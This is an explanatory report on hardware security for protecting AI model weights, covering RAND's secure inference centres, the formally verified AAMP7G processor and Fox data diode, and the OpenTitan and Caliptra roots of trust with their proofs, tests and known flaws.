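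One-way links also complicate the protocols. On an ordinary network, the receiver confirms each message and the sender repeats any that go missing. A diode cannot return a confirmation, so the sender may have to transmit everything more than once, and the receiver must put the pieces in order, discard duplicates and handle gaps. Each of these tasks adds states to the receiver, and an attacker who controls the sender can choose messages that drive the receiver into an unexpected state. A model checker can search for such cases. In this example, engineers would want to prove that for every possible sequence of messages, including malformed ones, the release realm stays within its quota and never sends one user's answer to another.

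RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method applies a single security strategy from the concept of the facility down to individual circuits, gives components only the features they need, and reserves formal methods for components that need high assurance. Leaving out features makes automatic proof easier because it limits state explosion. The method also addresses a weakness of the 2024 measure, which named neither the parts nor the properties to verify. A designer can start from what the facility must never do and derive what each circuit must never do, which provides a specification worth verifying the circuit against.

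RAND says that such centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies". In 2024 it wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Part of the difference is scope. The 2024 report covered five settings: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet and installation at a customer's site. RAND judged that standard industry methods and off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The new design covers only inference, in a purpose-built facility with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

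These restrictions remove many of the hardest problems. Training and research require frequent changes to the code and give many people a reason to work close to the weights. A facility whose software does not change can operate with a short list of approved programs, and its engineers do not have to repeat a proof after every update. RAND acknowledges that the restrictions limit the centres' general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Those who use the centres for these purposes may also find it easier to get help from national security agencies. In 2024, RAND considered such help likely to be necessary for SL5.

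The word "today" refers to the technologies, since RAND next recommends that interested parties begin detailed design and prototyping. A prototype would show whether the partitions and protocols work together at a useful speed, but it could not refute the experts who believe that nothing stops an OC5 operation. The weights are also trained elsewhere before they reach such a centre, and if a copy remains in an ordinary data centre, a thief can steal it without having to get past a diode. Protecting the weights throughout their existence therefore requires the training site to reach a comparable level of security, and the SL5 Task Force hopes to solve that part of the problem by 2028 or 2029.

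## The AAMP7G processor and the data diode

RAND's statement that a secure inference centre can use proven technologies is easiest to check for devices that isolate secret data, because governments and licensed bodies have certified such devices for about two decades. The AAMP7G, a microprocessor from the American aerospace company Rockwell Collins, runs programs of different secrecy levels on one chip and lets them exchange data only as a fixed policy allows. The Fox DataDiode, a Dutch network device, only passes signals in one direction. Both devices have certificates that rest partly on formal methods but cover very different claims.

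### Separate machines on one chip

The simplest way to keep two levels of secrecy apart is to give each its own computer. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), John Rushby proposed treating every secure system as if it consisted of separate machines joined by a few controlled links. A small program, now called a separation kernel, would let these machines share one processor. The kernel would only keep the machines apart, and trusted programs on the links would decide which data could pass, so engineers could verify the kernel without studying those programs.

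Rockwell Collins built such a kernel into the AAMP7G's microcode, the on-chip sequences of elementary operations that carry out the processor's instructions. The kernel therefore sits below all software, including the operating system. According to the company's slides *A High Assurance Partitioned Development Environment* (2003), the designers planned for formal verification from the start and limited the kernel's functions accordingly.

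The chip divides its work among partitions, each with its own time slices and areas of memory. During a slice, only one partition uses the processor. A memory-management unit checks the address of every transfer, and if the address is outside the partition's areas, the unit withholds the data or blocks the write. Two partitions can communicate only if the system's designer lets their areas overlap. An interrupt, a signal that an event needs handling, has to wait for a slice of the partition it belongs to. If a sensor detects tampering, the processor stops following its normal schedule and gives each partition a turn to run an emergency routine, which can erase secrets.

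Only microcode needs to read the tables that define the partitions. Hardin (2010) explains in *Design and Verification of Microprocessor Systems for High-Assurance Applications* that this reduced the verification to checking whether the partitioning microcode works correctly and whether any other microcode accesses the tables.

### The separation theorem

A proof of separation needs an exact definition of it, and no standard provided one. Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet (2003), in *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy*, wrote their own. They divide the machine's state into segments, such as areas of memory, and give each partition a set of them. A policy lists, for each segment, the segments that may influence it directly. The theorem, now known as GWV after their initials, is that a segment's contents after one step depend on only three things:

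- what the segment held before the step
- which partition is running
- the contents of those segments of the running partition that the policy allows to influence it

In simplified notation, let cur(s) be the partition running in state s, M(p) the segments of partition p, D(g) the segments that may influence segment g, and val(g, s) the contents of g. Take any two states s and s′ that satisfy these conditions:

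cur(s) = cur(s′)

val(g, s) = val(g, s′)

val(h, s) = val(h, s′) for every h in D(g) ∩ M(cur(s))

Then val(g, next(s)) = val(g, next(s′)), where next(s) is the state one step after s.

Even if the two states differ in everything else, such as a key that another partition holds, g must end up with the same contents. Like non-interference, the theorem compares two runs, but it permits the flows named in the policy. It covers only one step. Over several steps, data can travel through a chain of permitted links, so a designer has to check where such chains lead.

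The theorem implies, as special cases, three properties that other researchers had suggested for separation kernels. A running partition cannot affect a segment that the policy puts beyond its influence. Its effect on any segment depends only on the partition itself and what that segment already held. Its own segments cannot receive data from segments outside it. The theorem allows a segment to change by itself, so a system can still have a free-running clock or receive data from outside the system.

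To show that the definition was useful, Greve and colleagues used it to prove a firewall correct. In their example, partition b must never receive sensitive data. The firewall runs in partition f and passes cleaned data to b through a segment called the outbox. They assumed that no other partition can influence b, that the firewall can influence only the outbox, and that the firewall never puts sensitive data there. From these assumptions, they used ACL2, a theorem prover based on the programming language Lisp, to prove that b never acquires sensitive data if it starts without any.

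A reader can reconstruct the argument from their axioms by comparing the real machine with an imaginary copy in which everything outside b has been wiped clean. If b is running, the copy contains no sensitive data, and by one axiom a step cannot create such data from nothing, so b is still clean in the copy after the step. The separation theorem guarantees that b's segments have the same contents in both machines, so b is clean in the real one too. If a partition other than b or f is running, it has no influence over b, and a similar comparison works for each segment of b separately. If f is running, it can change only the outbox, and the assumption about the firewall covers that case. Since b stays clean in each step, it stays clean after any number of steps.

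In this example, the kernel's proof guarantees that data can reach b only through the firewall. The firewall program has to recognise sensitive data itself, which is a separate and often harder problem.

### From the policy to the microcode

Rockwell Collins next had to show that the real chip obeys the policy. Its engineers wrote two models of the partitioning system in ACL2. The abstract model represents the schedule of partitions as a simple list, which makes it easy to reason about. The low-level model represents the microcode, and its memory is one long row of numbered cells with only two operations, read and write. Greve, Richards and Wilding (2004), in *A Summary of Intrinsic Partitioning Verification*, describe three groups of proofs:

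1. The policy implies the properties people expect of a separation kernel, as in the firewall example.
2. The abstract model obeys the policy.
3. The low-level model corresponds to the abstract model.

The last group was difficult because the low-level model stores data in cells that point to other cells, rather than in lists, and the tables built from these cells have entries with dozens of fields. Whenever the microcode writes to a cell, the proof must show that the write has not damaged another table. The engineers developed a library of reusable lemmas for these proofs.

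The engineers wrote the low-level model by hand, so someone had to check it against the microcode by eye. They therefore kept the model, about 3,000 lines long, close enough to the microcode to compare line by line. A more convenient representation of memory would have made the proof easier, but the model would have looked less like the microcode. At microcode address 0531, for instance, the model has a single line that reads a partition's time allotment from memory.

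A team from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which evaluates equipment for protecting government secrets, worked with the company on this comparison in March 2004. The company supplied listings of both texts, cross-references between them, and a tool that finds all microcode that can run with memory protection switched off. The reviewers accounted for every line of that microcode and every line of the model, so neither contained anything missing from the other.

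Wilding (2006), in *Using Formal Methods in a Security Certification*, mentions hundreds of pages of definitions and lemmas. The evaluators did not have to follow them because ACL2 could replay the proofs in about four hours. The company spent nearly all of its project time constructing the proofs, while the evaluators spent most of their time on the comparison with the microcode.

### What the AAMP7G proof leaves out

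The lowest model describes microcode, so the proof assumes that the circuits execute each microcode operation as documented. A wiring mistake in the memory-management unit could break separation without contradicting the theorem. Verifying the RTL would address that gap, but the published account does not describe such a proof.

The theorem also assumes that the machine starts in a secure state, with tables that have the right structure and do not overlap. Greve and colleagues noted in 2003 that correct start-up needs a separate demonstration. The theorem does not establish that the policy is sensible, either. The engineers compute the AAMP7G's permitted influences from its configuration tables, so if a designer mistakenly gives two partitions the same area of memory, the resulting flow counts as permitted in the model. The engineers proved that the permissions stay the same from one step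 to the next, but the chip can also let a privileged partition change memory areas during operation. A designer who uses this option would need a further argument.

People can also misapply the theorem. Alves-Foss and Taylor (2004), in *An Analysis of the GWV Security Policy*, found parts of the 2003 definition ambiguous. Hardin reports two of their examples of misuse: leaving relevant parts of the machine out of the model, and choosing steps that are too long. If the model omits a register that keeps its value when the processor switches partitions, one program could leave a secret there for the next to read, and the theorem would still hold for the model. The NSA review addressed this risk for the AAMP7G, but only people can judge whether a model is complete.

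On the AAMP7G, a step normally consists of loading a partition, running it for its time slice and saving its state. The theorem compares the contents of segments before and after a step. It does not cover how long operations take or how much power they use, both of which could leak information. Fixed time slices may limit these leaks, but Greve and colleagues say they set out to prove the separation of state between partitions.

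### The certificate and the Common Criteria

The NSA certified the AAMP7G in May 2005, and Rockwell Collins announced the certification that August. According to BATTLESPACE Updates' *NEW TECHNOLOGIES* (2005), the chip can simultaneously process information "from unclassified through top secret codeword". The company planned to use it in an encryption device for military communications, and the NSA was evaluating that device separately.

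According to the same notice, the formal techniques are those specified by EAL7, the highest of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Each product has a document, called a security target, that describes what it protects, against which threats and under which assumptions. The levels measure how thoroughly the developer and an independent laboratory have examined those claims. A product with a narrow claim can therefore reach EAL7 while a more useful product stays at EAL4.

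At EAL1 the evaluation consists mainly of functional tests. More design documents and deeper analysis follow at the middle levels, and EAL5 and EAL6 add semi-formal descriptions, which use a restricted notation with defined meaning. EAL7 requires mathematics as well. Its main demands on the design are:

- a formal model of the security policy
- a formal specification of the security functions at the product's interfaces
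- a formal description of the high-level design
- proofs that these formal descriptions correspond to one another
- a complete mapping between the design and its implementation
- an internal structure of minimal complexity

The laboratory also tests the product down to its implementation and looks for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could exploit. The standard does not require a formal proof that extends to the finished product, so people still have to judge whether the implementation matches the design, as the NSA's reviewers did for the microcode.

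The NSA certified the AAMP7G through its own process. The company's slides *Robust Verification Tools for Improved Secure System Evaluation* describe the NSA's formal requirements as "patterned after" those of EAL7+ for development evidence, which is only one part of a Common Criteria evaluation. The slides are more precise than the preface to Hardin's book, which lists the chip as certified at EAL7. NSA involvement was normal at that level. Taylor (2005) said in a conference talk that commercial laboratories in the American scheme evaluated products up to EAL4, and the NSA evaluated anything higher.

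### How a data diode works

Fox Crypto, a company in Delft that now trades as Sentyron, designed its diode to have almost nothing to verify. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes one metal box between two networks. Light from the sending (upstream) network enters through an optical fibre. A photocell converts it into an electrical signal, which crosses the box, and a light source converts the signal back into light for the receiving (downstream) network. The only fibre on the downstream side leads out. The box contains no software, programmable logic or memory, and it comes in versions for 1 and 10 gigabits per second.

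The security policy allows information to flow from upstream to downstream but not back. In non-interference terms, the downstream signals are the secret inputs and the upstream port is the public output. The design is so simple that a proof only has to establish that no connection leads from those inputs to that output. The device has no memory, so there are no sequences of states to search. The AAMP7G proof, by contrast, had to cover microcode that works through tables of arbitrary length.

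A diagram of the connections does not show every path an electrical signal might take, such as a leak through the power supply. The evaluation laboratory, Riscure, therefore measured how strongly a signal from the receiver on the downstream side would appear on the device's power connections. The output of that receiver is not connected to the rest of the circuit. *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (Ton, 2023) records that the evaluators spent ten days testing and concluded that no signal from the downstream network could reach the device's other interfaces.

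The device met EAL7+ in September 2023. The plus sign refers to two additions, a summary of the architecture and a systematic procedure for correcting flaws, neither of which involves further proofs. TrustCB's *Certificate* (2023) expires in September 2028 and was reissued in December 2025 to correct the company's name. An earlier version of the diode received an EAL7+ certificate in 2010, according to the certification database sec-certs. Arbit, a competitor, has described its own diode as one of only two products listed at EAL7+. The other was probably the Fox device, in which case only data diodes held the highest grade at that time.

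A foreign buyer's own authorities may not accept the whole evaluation. The international recognition agreement covers only evidence up to EAL2, and the European one covers evidence up to EAL4 for this product. The formal part belongs to the higher levels, so an American AI company with a government customer might have to get that part assessed again.

### What a diode does not protect

The certificate depends on three conditions outside the device. Diodes pointing the same way must be the only connection between the two networks. The site must protect the device to the stricter of the two networks' standards. Nobody on the downstream network may control the device's power supply. The last condition is needed because the upstream port also emits light, so that ordinary network equipment can establish a link with it. Someone who could switch the device on and off from the downstream side could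 use that light to send a message upstream.

Ton also says the device depends critically on its delivery process. A capable state could build an identical-looking box with a hidden return path and swap it for the real one in transit. The manufacturer therefore sends the installation manual, which includes instructions for checking the device on arrival, separately through a secure electronic channel.

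A diode prevents leaks only from its downstream side, so only the intake diode in the three-realm facility described earlier protects the confidentiality of the weights. The exit diode protects their integrity, since outsiders cannot tamper with them through that link.

Harmful data can also travel in the permitted direction. A malformed file could exploit a flaw in the program that receives it and give an attacker control of a computer on the protected side. The intruder could not send anything back through the diode, but could still destroy data or look for another way to send data out. Because the diode blocks replies, the computers on either side also need special software. On the upstream side, a program has to answer the sender itself and repackage the data for one-way transmission. The diode's certificate does not cover any of this software.

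The lack of replies makes large files particularly difficult to send. Suppose an operator sends a 1 TB model into a facility in a billion packets of 1,000 bytes, and the link loses one packet in a million. About 1,000 packets will be missing. If the operator sends everything twice and losses are independent, a given packet has a one in a trillion chance of being lost both times, so about one transfer in a thousand would be incomplete. Real losses often come in bursts, such as when a receiver falls behind, so operators need checksums and redundant data that can repair longer gaps.

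### Comparing the two devices

| | AAMP7G | Fox DataDiode |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted part | Microcode modelled in about 3,000 lines, the circuits that execute it and the configuration tables | Two optical transceivers and the connection between them |
| Claim | One step changes a segment only as the policy allows | No information flows from downstream to upstream |
| Flows it can permit | Any that the designer configures | One fixed direction |
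| Link to the real device | Line-by-line review of the microcode | Mapping to the implementation and physical tests |
| Certificate | NSA, 2005 | EAL7+, 2023 to 2028 |

The AAMP7G needed much more mathematical work than the diode because it does much more. It can let one program send another a particular kind of message while keeping everything else separate. The diode's formal argument is small, and more of its assurance comes from tests, audits of the development and production sites, and control of delivery.

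The security claim for the diode is also stronger within its narrow scope. Its policy is built into the hardware, so nobody can misconfigure it, and the evaluators tested for leaks that a logical model doesn't cover. The AAMP7G proof covers a richer set of rules, but it doesn't extend below the microcode, and its guarantee depends on how the processor is configured.

For an AI facility, the choice depends mainly on which data flows it needs and how much space it has. Rockwell Collins promoted its chip as a smaller, cheaper and lower-power replacement for existing encryption devices, and these advantages matter in military radios. A data centre has room for physically separate machines connected by diodes, as RAND proposes. A separation kernel is useful where data must flow both ways under detailed rules, for example in a small controller that handles approval requests. The AAMP7G is a processor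 for embedded systems, and its proof does not cover an accelerator that holds the weights and serves several users at once.

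## OpenTitan and Caliptra, the open roots of trust

Diodes and separation processors restrict where data can go, but the computers on either side must also run the software their owner approved. The root of trust, the block that holds a device's identity keys, provides evidence that they do. Manufacturers have usually kept the designs of these blocks secret, but anyone can read the circuit code of OpenTitan and Caliptra, so outsiders can see which parts engineers have proved correct and which they have only tested.

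### From power-on to attestation

MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, a study of flaws in such devices, describe the start-up sequence that both designs follow in outline:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs code from read-only memory (ROM), whose contents the factory fixed.
2. The ROM code loads the first updatable program and checks its digital signature against a public key. The key sits in the ROM, in fuses or in memory that accepts data only once. If the check fails, the program does not run.
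3. The ROM code computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. This hash is the program's measurement.
4. It combines the measurement with a secret unique to the chip and derives a new secret for the program.
5. The program does the same for its successor, and so on up the chain.
6. When a remote computer requests an attestation, the device signs its measurements with a key derived from these secrets.

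In simplified notation, let U be the chip's unique secret, H the hash function, and F a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The first two programs, P₁ and P₂, receive the secrets

C₁ = F(U, H(P₁)) and C₂ = F(C₁, H(P₂)).

Changing P₁ changes C₁, C₂ and every key derived from them, so an altered program cannot sign with the original's keys. Because reversing F is infeasible, P₂ cannot compute U from C₂.

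The signature check and the measurement guard against different problems. Suppose the manufacturer signs version 3 of a program and later finds a flaw in it. The signature remains valid, so an attacker could reinstall version 3 unless the device also enforces a minimum version number. If that happens, a remote computer can still refuse to trust the device, because the measurement identifies version 3.

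Other protections depend on this chain. Suppose a company encrypts its model weights and runs a server that releases the decryption key only to accelerators that attest that they are running approved firmware. A thief who extracts U from one accelerator can use it with the approved firmware's hash, which is not secret, to compute the secrets that belong to that firmware. The thief can then sign a false attestation on any computer, and the server will release the key to the thief. The accelerator's memory isolation and encryption don't prevent this, even if they work perfectly. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes the same layering. Chips attest that they are genuine and up to date, confidential computing uses that attestation to show which code is running, and wider claims about a data centre could rest on both. The SL5 Task Force's draft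 accordingly requires a root of trust in accelerators.

The chain covers only what the device loaded. If an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program after start-up, the measurements stay the same.

### Where the two designs are in use

OpenTitan is a joint project of Google, the non-profit engineering company lowRISC and other partners. Its two complete designs are Earl Grey, a separate security chip, and Darjeeling, a block for use inside a larger chip. Both have gone into commercial production devices, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026). The chip maker Nuvoton makes the first Earl Grey chip, and Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing it were on sale. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow* names two Dell models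 and reports that Google planned to install the chip in its data centres during 2026. OpenTitan's timeline records that the company Rivos had securely provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling by October 2025.

Caliptra is closer to the hardware that runs AI models. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded it to supply a common root of trust for data-centre chips such as processors, GPUs and storage drives, according to *Caliptra* (2025) by the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project. Version 1.0 covered identity and measurement. Version 2.1 is a complete security subsystem with quantum-resistant cryptography and more key management, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025).

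There is little public information about specific chips. Microsoft (2025) lists Caliptra as part of its cloud's security architecture, and ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* reports that cloud providers increasingly embed it. The chip company Axiado has demonstrated a Caliptra-equipped controller alongside AMD server processors. A company's membership in the Caliptra project does not mean that a given GPU contains Caliptra, so a buyer has to ask about the exact product.

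### Proofs and tests in OpenTitan

OpenTitan contains about 445,000 lines of circuit code, and no single proof covers it. Its engineers choose a method for each part.

| Part | Method | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wires between blocks | Connectivity check | Proof |
| Building blocks of countermeasures | Property checks or simulation | Proof or tests |
| Functions of the Ibex processor core | Comparison with the instruction-set specification | Proof |
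| Ibex in OpenTitan's configuration | Random programs compared with a reference simulator | Tests |
| Circuits that hide secrets from power measurements | Analysis of the netlist | Proof and statistical tests |
| Protection against deliberately caused errors | Analysis of the netlist and simulation | Proof and tests |

For the connectivity check, an engineer lists pairs of ports that a wire should join, and the tool proves each connection for all inputs. OpenTitan's *Formal Verification Setup* describes the check's main use as exhaustive checking of system-level connections. This is useful for a security chip because a broken wire between a tamper sensor and the alarm could go unnoticed for years. The check does not detect unwanted wires, because the list includes only required connections.

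The countermeasures resist attackers who disturb a chip with a laser or a voltage spike to flip bits. If a register stored "locked" as 0 and "unlocked" as 1, one flipped bit would open the lock. OpenTitan's boot firmware instead encodes true and false as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1d4, which differ in eight bits. The chip's control circuits use the same idea for their internal states, and a value outside the permitted set triggers an error signal. The first of the three steps in OpenTitan's *Security Countermeasure Verification Framework* checks that signal in each reusable building block by formal proof or a simple simulation.

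In *Security Verification of the OpenTitan Hardware Root of Trust*, Oberg, Rizzo and Kastner (2023) looked for unintended flows of secrets by writing security requirements as formal properties and checking them with a commercial information-flow tool. The checks exposed weaknesses, which the engineers fixed in hardware.

Simulation still provides much of the evidence for the chip as a whole. According to daily.dev's summary of Google's announcement, the tests reach over 90 percent code and functional coverage, and more than 40,000 run each night. Code coverage is the share of the code that the tests have exercised. It can reach 100 percent even if a dangerous combination of events never occurs in any test.

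The boot code needs a separate analysis because it is software. *Preliminary Security Analysis, Formalisation, and Verification of OpenTitan Secure Boot Code* (Møller, Søndergaard and Jensen, 2021) models an attacker who makes three calls to the chip's hashing unit, choosing each time whether to set a key, send a message or wipe the unit. A model checker can check every such sequence, but the model excludes attacks that need more than three calls. Researchers have proved whole devices correct together with their software, but those devices were simpler than OpenTitan.

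### Proving a processor against its instruction set

The most complete published proofs cover Ibex, the small processor core that runs OpenTitan's code. They check the core against a specification of the RISC-V instruction set written in a language called Sail. This specification defines what every instruction must do to the registers and memory, so engineers do not have to think of each security property separately.

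Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues developed the method on CHERIoT-Ibex, a variant of Ibex that Microsoft designed (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, 2025). CHERIoT-Ibex replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities, each of which combines an address with a range of memory and a set of permissions. The hardware refuses any access outside that range or those permissions. A program can make new capabilities only from existing ones, and only by keeping or reducing their range and permissions. All the protection depends on this rule, called monotonicity, because a program that could widen a capability could read other programs' memory.

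Ploix and colleagues wrote a compiler that turns the Sail specification into a circuit, placed that circuit beside the core, and gave both the same instructions and data. The core works on several instructions at once and updates different registers at different times, so a direct comparison would fail even for a correct design. They therefore evaluated the specification when an instruction finished its execution stage, carried the result with the instruction, and compared that result with each register update when the update occurred.

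The overall argument is an induction over instructions. Let aₙ be the specification's state before instruction n, and let cₙ be the core's state at that point, translated into the specification's form.

- Ploix and colleagues assume that a₀ = c₀, so both start in the same state.
- If aₙ = cₙ, the instruction proofs show that both produce the same result. Further proofs show that nothing changes that result before the next instruction reads it. Hence aₙ₊₁ = cₙ₊₁.
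- A separate proof shows that the core never gets stuck, so the comparison continues forever.

With similar proofs about memory, it follows that the core always sends the same memory requests as the specification, in the same order.

Ploix and colleagues found the inductive invariants they needed by studying failed proofs. One important invariant concerns how the core stores compressed capabilities. To save time, the core keeps precomputed correction values beside each capability, and these must always match its address. Proving this directly was difficult, so they showed for each block that if the capabilities entering it and stored in it are correct, those leaving it are also correct. The complete invariant then took about two minutes to prove.

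They found around 30 bugs, four of which broke monotonicity. One was an arithmetic overflow in a check that compared the requested address with t − w, where t is the top of the permitted range and w is the width of the access. For t = 0 and w = 4, the subtraction wraps around to 2³² − 4, so accesses far outside the range could pass. Another bug occurred only in a rare sequence of events. A certain illegal instruction correctly raised an error, but the core still sent its load request to memory. If the reply arrived just as a later instruction finished, the core merged the two addresses into one capability without checking its range.

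The same method found a memory protection bug in Ibex itself, although the design was already mature and extensively tested. If a program changed the protection rules with one particular instruction, the core checked the next instruction under the old rules. Ploix and colleagues do not consider the bug a significant vulnerability, but it shows that a proof can find errors that years of simulation missed.

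lowRISC has since reproduced the Ibex proof with free tools, including rIC3, the model checker from Su and colleagues' comparison. About 900 properties pass in under 45 minutes on a good machine, most of them by induction over one or two cycles. The project reruns the proof automatically as the design changes, so a new error would normally come to light within hours.

lowRISC infers that any security property of RISC-V also holds for Ibex. That is true only of properties that the specification can express. It does not describe how long an instruction takes, and other researchers found a timing leak in CHERIoT-Ibex that this kind of proof cannot detect. Ploix and colleagues also left out debug mode, memory bus errors and the results of multiplication and division, and assumed that memory replies within ten cycles. They proved the core against their own modified version of the specification.

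The 2025 proofs also don't cover the configuration planned for OpenTitan's next chip, Earl Grey 2. OpenTitan (2026) plans to include the CHERIoT version of Ibex as an option, so that existing software can still use the older memory protection. The proofs covered capabilities and the older protection only in separate configurations, so a core that offers both will need its own proof.

### Keeping keys from leaking through power use

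A chip's power consumption depends on the data it processes, so an attacker with a probe can sometimes recover a key by measuring it. Masking counters this by splitting each secret bit into random shares. For a secret bit b, the chip picks a random bit b₁ and stores b₀ = b ⊕ b₁, where ⊕ means exclusive-or. Each share alone is random, so an attacker needs both to recover b.

Multiplying two masked bits a and b is the delicate step. In a common scheme, one share of the product is

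a₀b₀ ⊕ (a₀b₁ ⊕ r),

where r is a fresh random bit. Every intermediate value in this order is independent of the secrets. A synthesis program, however, may notice that it can save a gate by computing a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁) ⊕ r instead. The output is identical, so an equivalence check passes, but one wire now carries b₀ ⊕ b₁, which is the secret b itself. lowRISC warns about this kind of optimisation and places barriers in the RTL to prevent it.

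OpenTitan's engineers check the masking with CocoAlma, their default tool for new masked designs. The tool, from Graz University of Technology, proves that shares of a secret never combine anywhere in a netlist, even briefly while signals settle. The proof usually covers a netlist produced by the free synthesis program Yosys, which can differ from the netlist sent to the factory. For one central part of the encryption circuit, the partners extended the check to the gate-level netlist after synthesis.

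CocoAlma also cannot check whether the circuit's random numbers are random enough. For that, the engineers use PROLEAD, which simulates the netlist with fixed and random data and tests whether any wire's values differ statistically between the two. The encryption circuit passed, but the researchers who helped with the analysis noticed a potential weakness in the random number generator. The engineers replaced the generator before manufacturing the first production chips.

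Errors that an attacker causes deliberately require a separate analysis. OpenTitan runs a second copy of the Ibex core in step with the first and raises an alarm if they disagree. A proof that the core follows its instruction set does not cover this protection, because it assumes that no bits flip. Researchers working with lowRISC used a formal method to search for faults the second core would not catch, then ran simulations to check whether software would let an attacker exploit them. They found a vulnerability, which the engineers fixed before production. The result applies only to the faults they modeled, so an attacker who can cause more errors at once, or different ones, may still succeed.

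### The evidence for Caliptra

When Microsoft launched Caliptra, it wrote that the technology produces "cryptographic proofs" about a chip's protections. These are signed attestations, which give evidence about a running device, not formal verification of the design. A public proof report for Caliptra's cryptographic circuits, with properties and run times like those for Ibex, is hard to find. *Verifying a Caliptra Boot-FSM Bug with Mununu* describes a formal check of one bug in the circuit that controls start-up, which falls far short of proving the whole block correct.

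Much of the detailed public evidence comes from searches for flaws, mostly in firmware. The security company NCC Group (2023) reviewed the code by hand and found several noteworthy flaws in the part that derives identities for other components. The auditors had to work from an outdated specification because the current draft was private, and anyone attempting a formal proof would have had to do the same.

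MacDonald and colleagues examined 295 changes to Caliptra's core firmware after a release in March 2026 and identified 34 fixes for security-relevant bugs, five of which had published vulnerability numbers. Nearly half of the fixes involved missing or faulty checks of permissions or signatures, or values that could change between a check and their use. In one earlier case, the firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller had the privilege to issue them. Such a bug causes no memory error or crash, so a tool can recognise it only if somebody has specified which callers may issue which commands. Caliptra's firmware now offers more than 100 commands, and each needs such a rule, so RAND's advice to give critical hardware few features applies here too.

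### Flaws that formal tools missed

Hack@DAC is a contest in which teams search for security flaws that the organisers have planted in a chip design. Fung, Sadeghi and Rajendran (2018) drew on it in *When a Patch is Not Enough*, the study known as HardFails, which appeared at a security conference in 2019. They found that standard verification methods miss certain classes of hardware bug that software can exploit, and they wrote a working attack on one contest flaw that had escaped detection. They blame subtle interactions between hardware and software, which teams can easily overlook when they search one block at a time.

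For example, a chip's designers might mistakenly give its key store and serial port overlapping address ranges. Any program may use the serial port, so when a program writes to a shared address, the access check allows the write, but the key store also receives the data. Each block meets its specification, so a proof of either one succeeds. A model checker could find the mistake by checking that no address selects two devices, but an engineer has to think of that property, and the tool has to handle the part of the chip where the blocks connect. Because of state explosion, engineers often verify blocks separately and assume that neighbouring blocks work correctly.

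The processor proofs of 2025 and 2026 largely solve this problem inside the core. They check the core against the instruction-set specification instead of a list of properties that engineers might leave incomplete, and they use inductive invariants so that the tools can finish the proof. No comparable specification exists for all the hardware around the core.

AI models have searched some of that remaining area for bugs. MacDonald and colleagues gave AI agents each project's threat model and required them to use the project's own test environment to reproduce any bugs they found. One scan of Earl Grey's top level, where the blocks connect, cost $146 and produced five findings, all of which maintainers confirmed as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. The scan included chip-specific parts such as the flash memory controller and the alert handler, which the Ibex proof does not cover.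 The exact flaws remain confidential while the maintainers work on fixes.

Maintainers confirmed 64 findings across Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third project. There are fewer distinct bugs, because 37 of the findings come from repeated scans of the same firmware and the count includes duplicates. A finding also counts if a required countermeasure is missing, even if nobody has shown an attack. Experts disagreed about such cases, and when several judged the same findings from the repeatedly scanned firmware, their verdicts matched only 51 percent of the time before the team settled the disputes.

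A clean scan also does not prove that a design has no bugs. Of the 34 known Caliptra bugs, the system found 10 with one AI model and 17 with another. With the weaker model, it first detected 18 but wrongly dismissed eight of them. Contest results need similar caution, because MacDonald and colleagues cite work showing that language models can detect planted flaws by comparing the altered design with the original, which is impossible for a flaw that was there from the start.

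### Rerunning the proof and trusting the chip

Ibex is an open design, so anyone can download it with its specification and the tools, and repeat the proof in less than an hour. A sceptical buyer can also run an independent checker on rIC3's results. For the AAMP7G, by contrast, the NSA's evaluators needed confidential listings from the manufacturer.

However, lowRISC offers OpenTitan's full verification reports and certification documents as benefits of membership, and restricts some fault-injection tools to paying members of a higher tier. Attackers, too, can read the published code, and the AI system that found the five hardware bugs is public. A state could run that system repeatedly against a chip already in data centres, when the owner can no longer correct the circuit. Publication therefore helps defenders most before manufacture.

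A buyer also has to establish which design is in the chip. A proof that passes today may cover newer code than the factory used, or a configuration with different options. With Caliptra, the chip maker connects the block to its own fuses, memory and debug ports, so a GPU could contain an exact copy of the published block and still expose its secrets through a proprietary circuit beside it.

Rerunning the proof cannot show whether a manufactured chip matches the verified design. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, therefore worked with the design teams of Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton to attack physical OpenTitan chips in its laboratory. The institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work covered engineering samples and production chips and led to several hardening measures. These tests show how the examined chips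 behave under attack, but a buyer still needs a way to tell whether the chip in a particular server matches them.

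## Knox and Parfait, hardware security modules proved down to their wires

In 2024 RAND recommended developing devices modelled on hardware security modules (HSMs), with an interface specialised for machine learning. Such a device is plausible because most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to all its weights. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have built and verified small conventional HSMs, which protect keys and passwords. Their proofs connect a specification of a few dozen lines to the signals on the device's wires in every clock cycle.

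### Why HSMs suit proof

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small separate computer with its own processor, program and memory. It holds a secret and communicates with a larger computer, the host, over one narrow connection. A certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites, uses an HSM to sign certificates. The host sends a message and receives a signature, but no command returns the signing key, so an attacker who takes over the host can request signatures but cannot extract the key.

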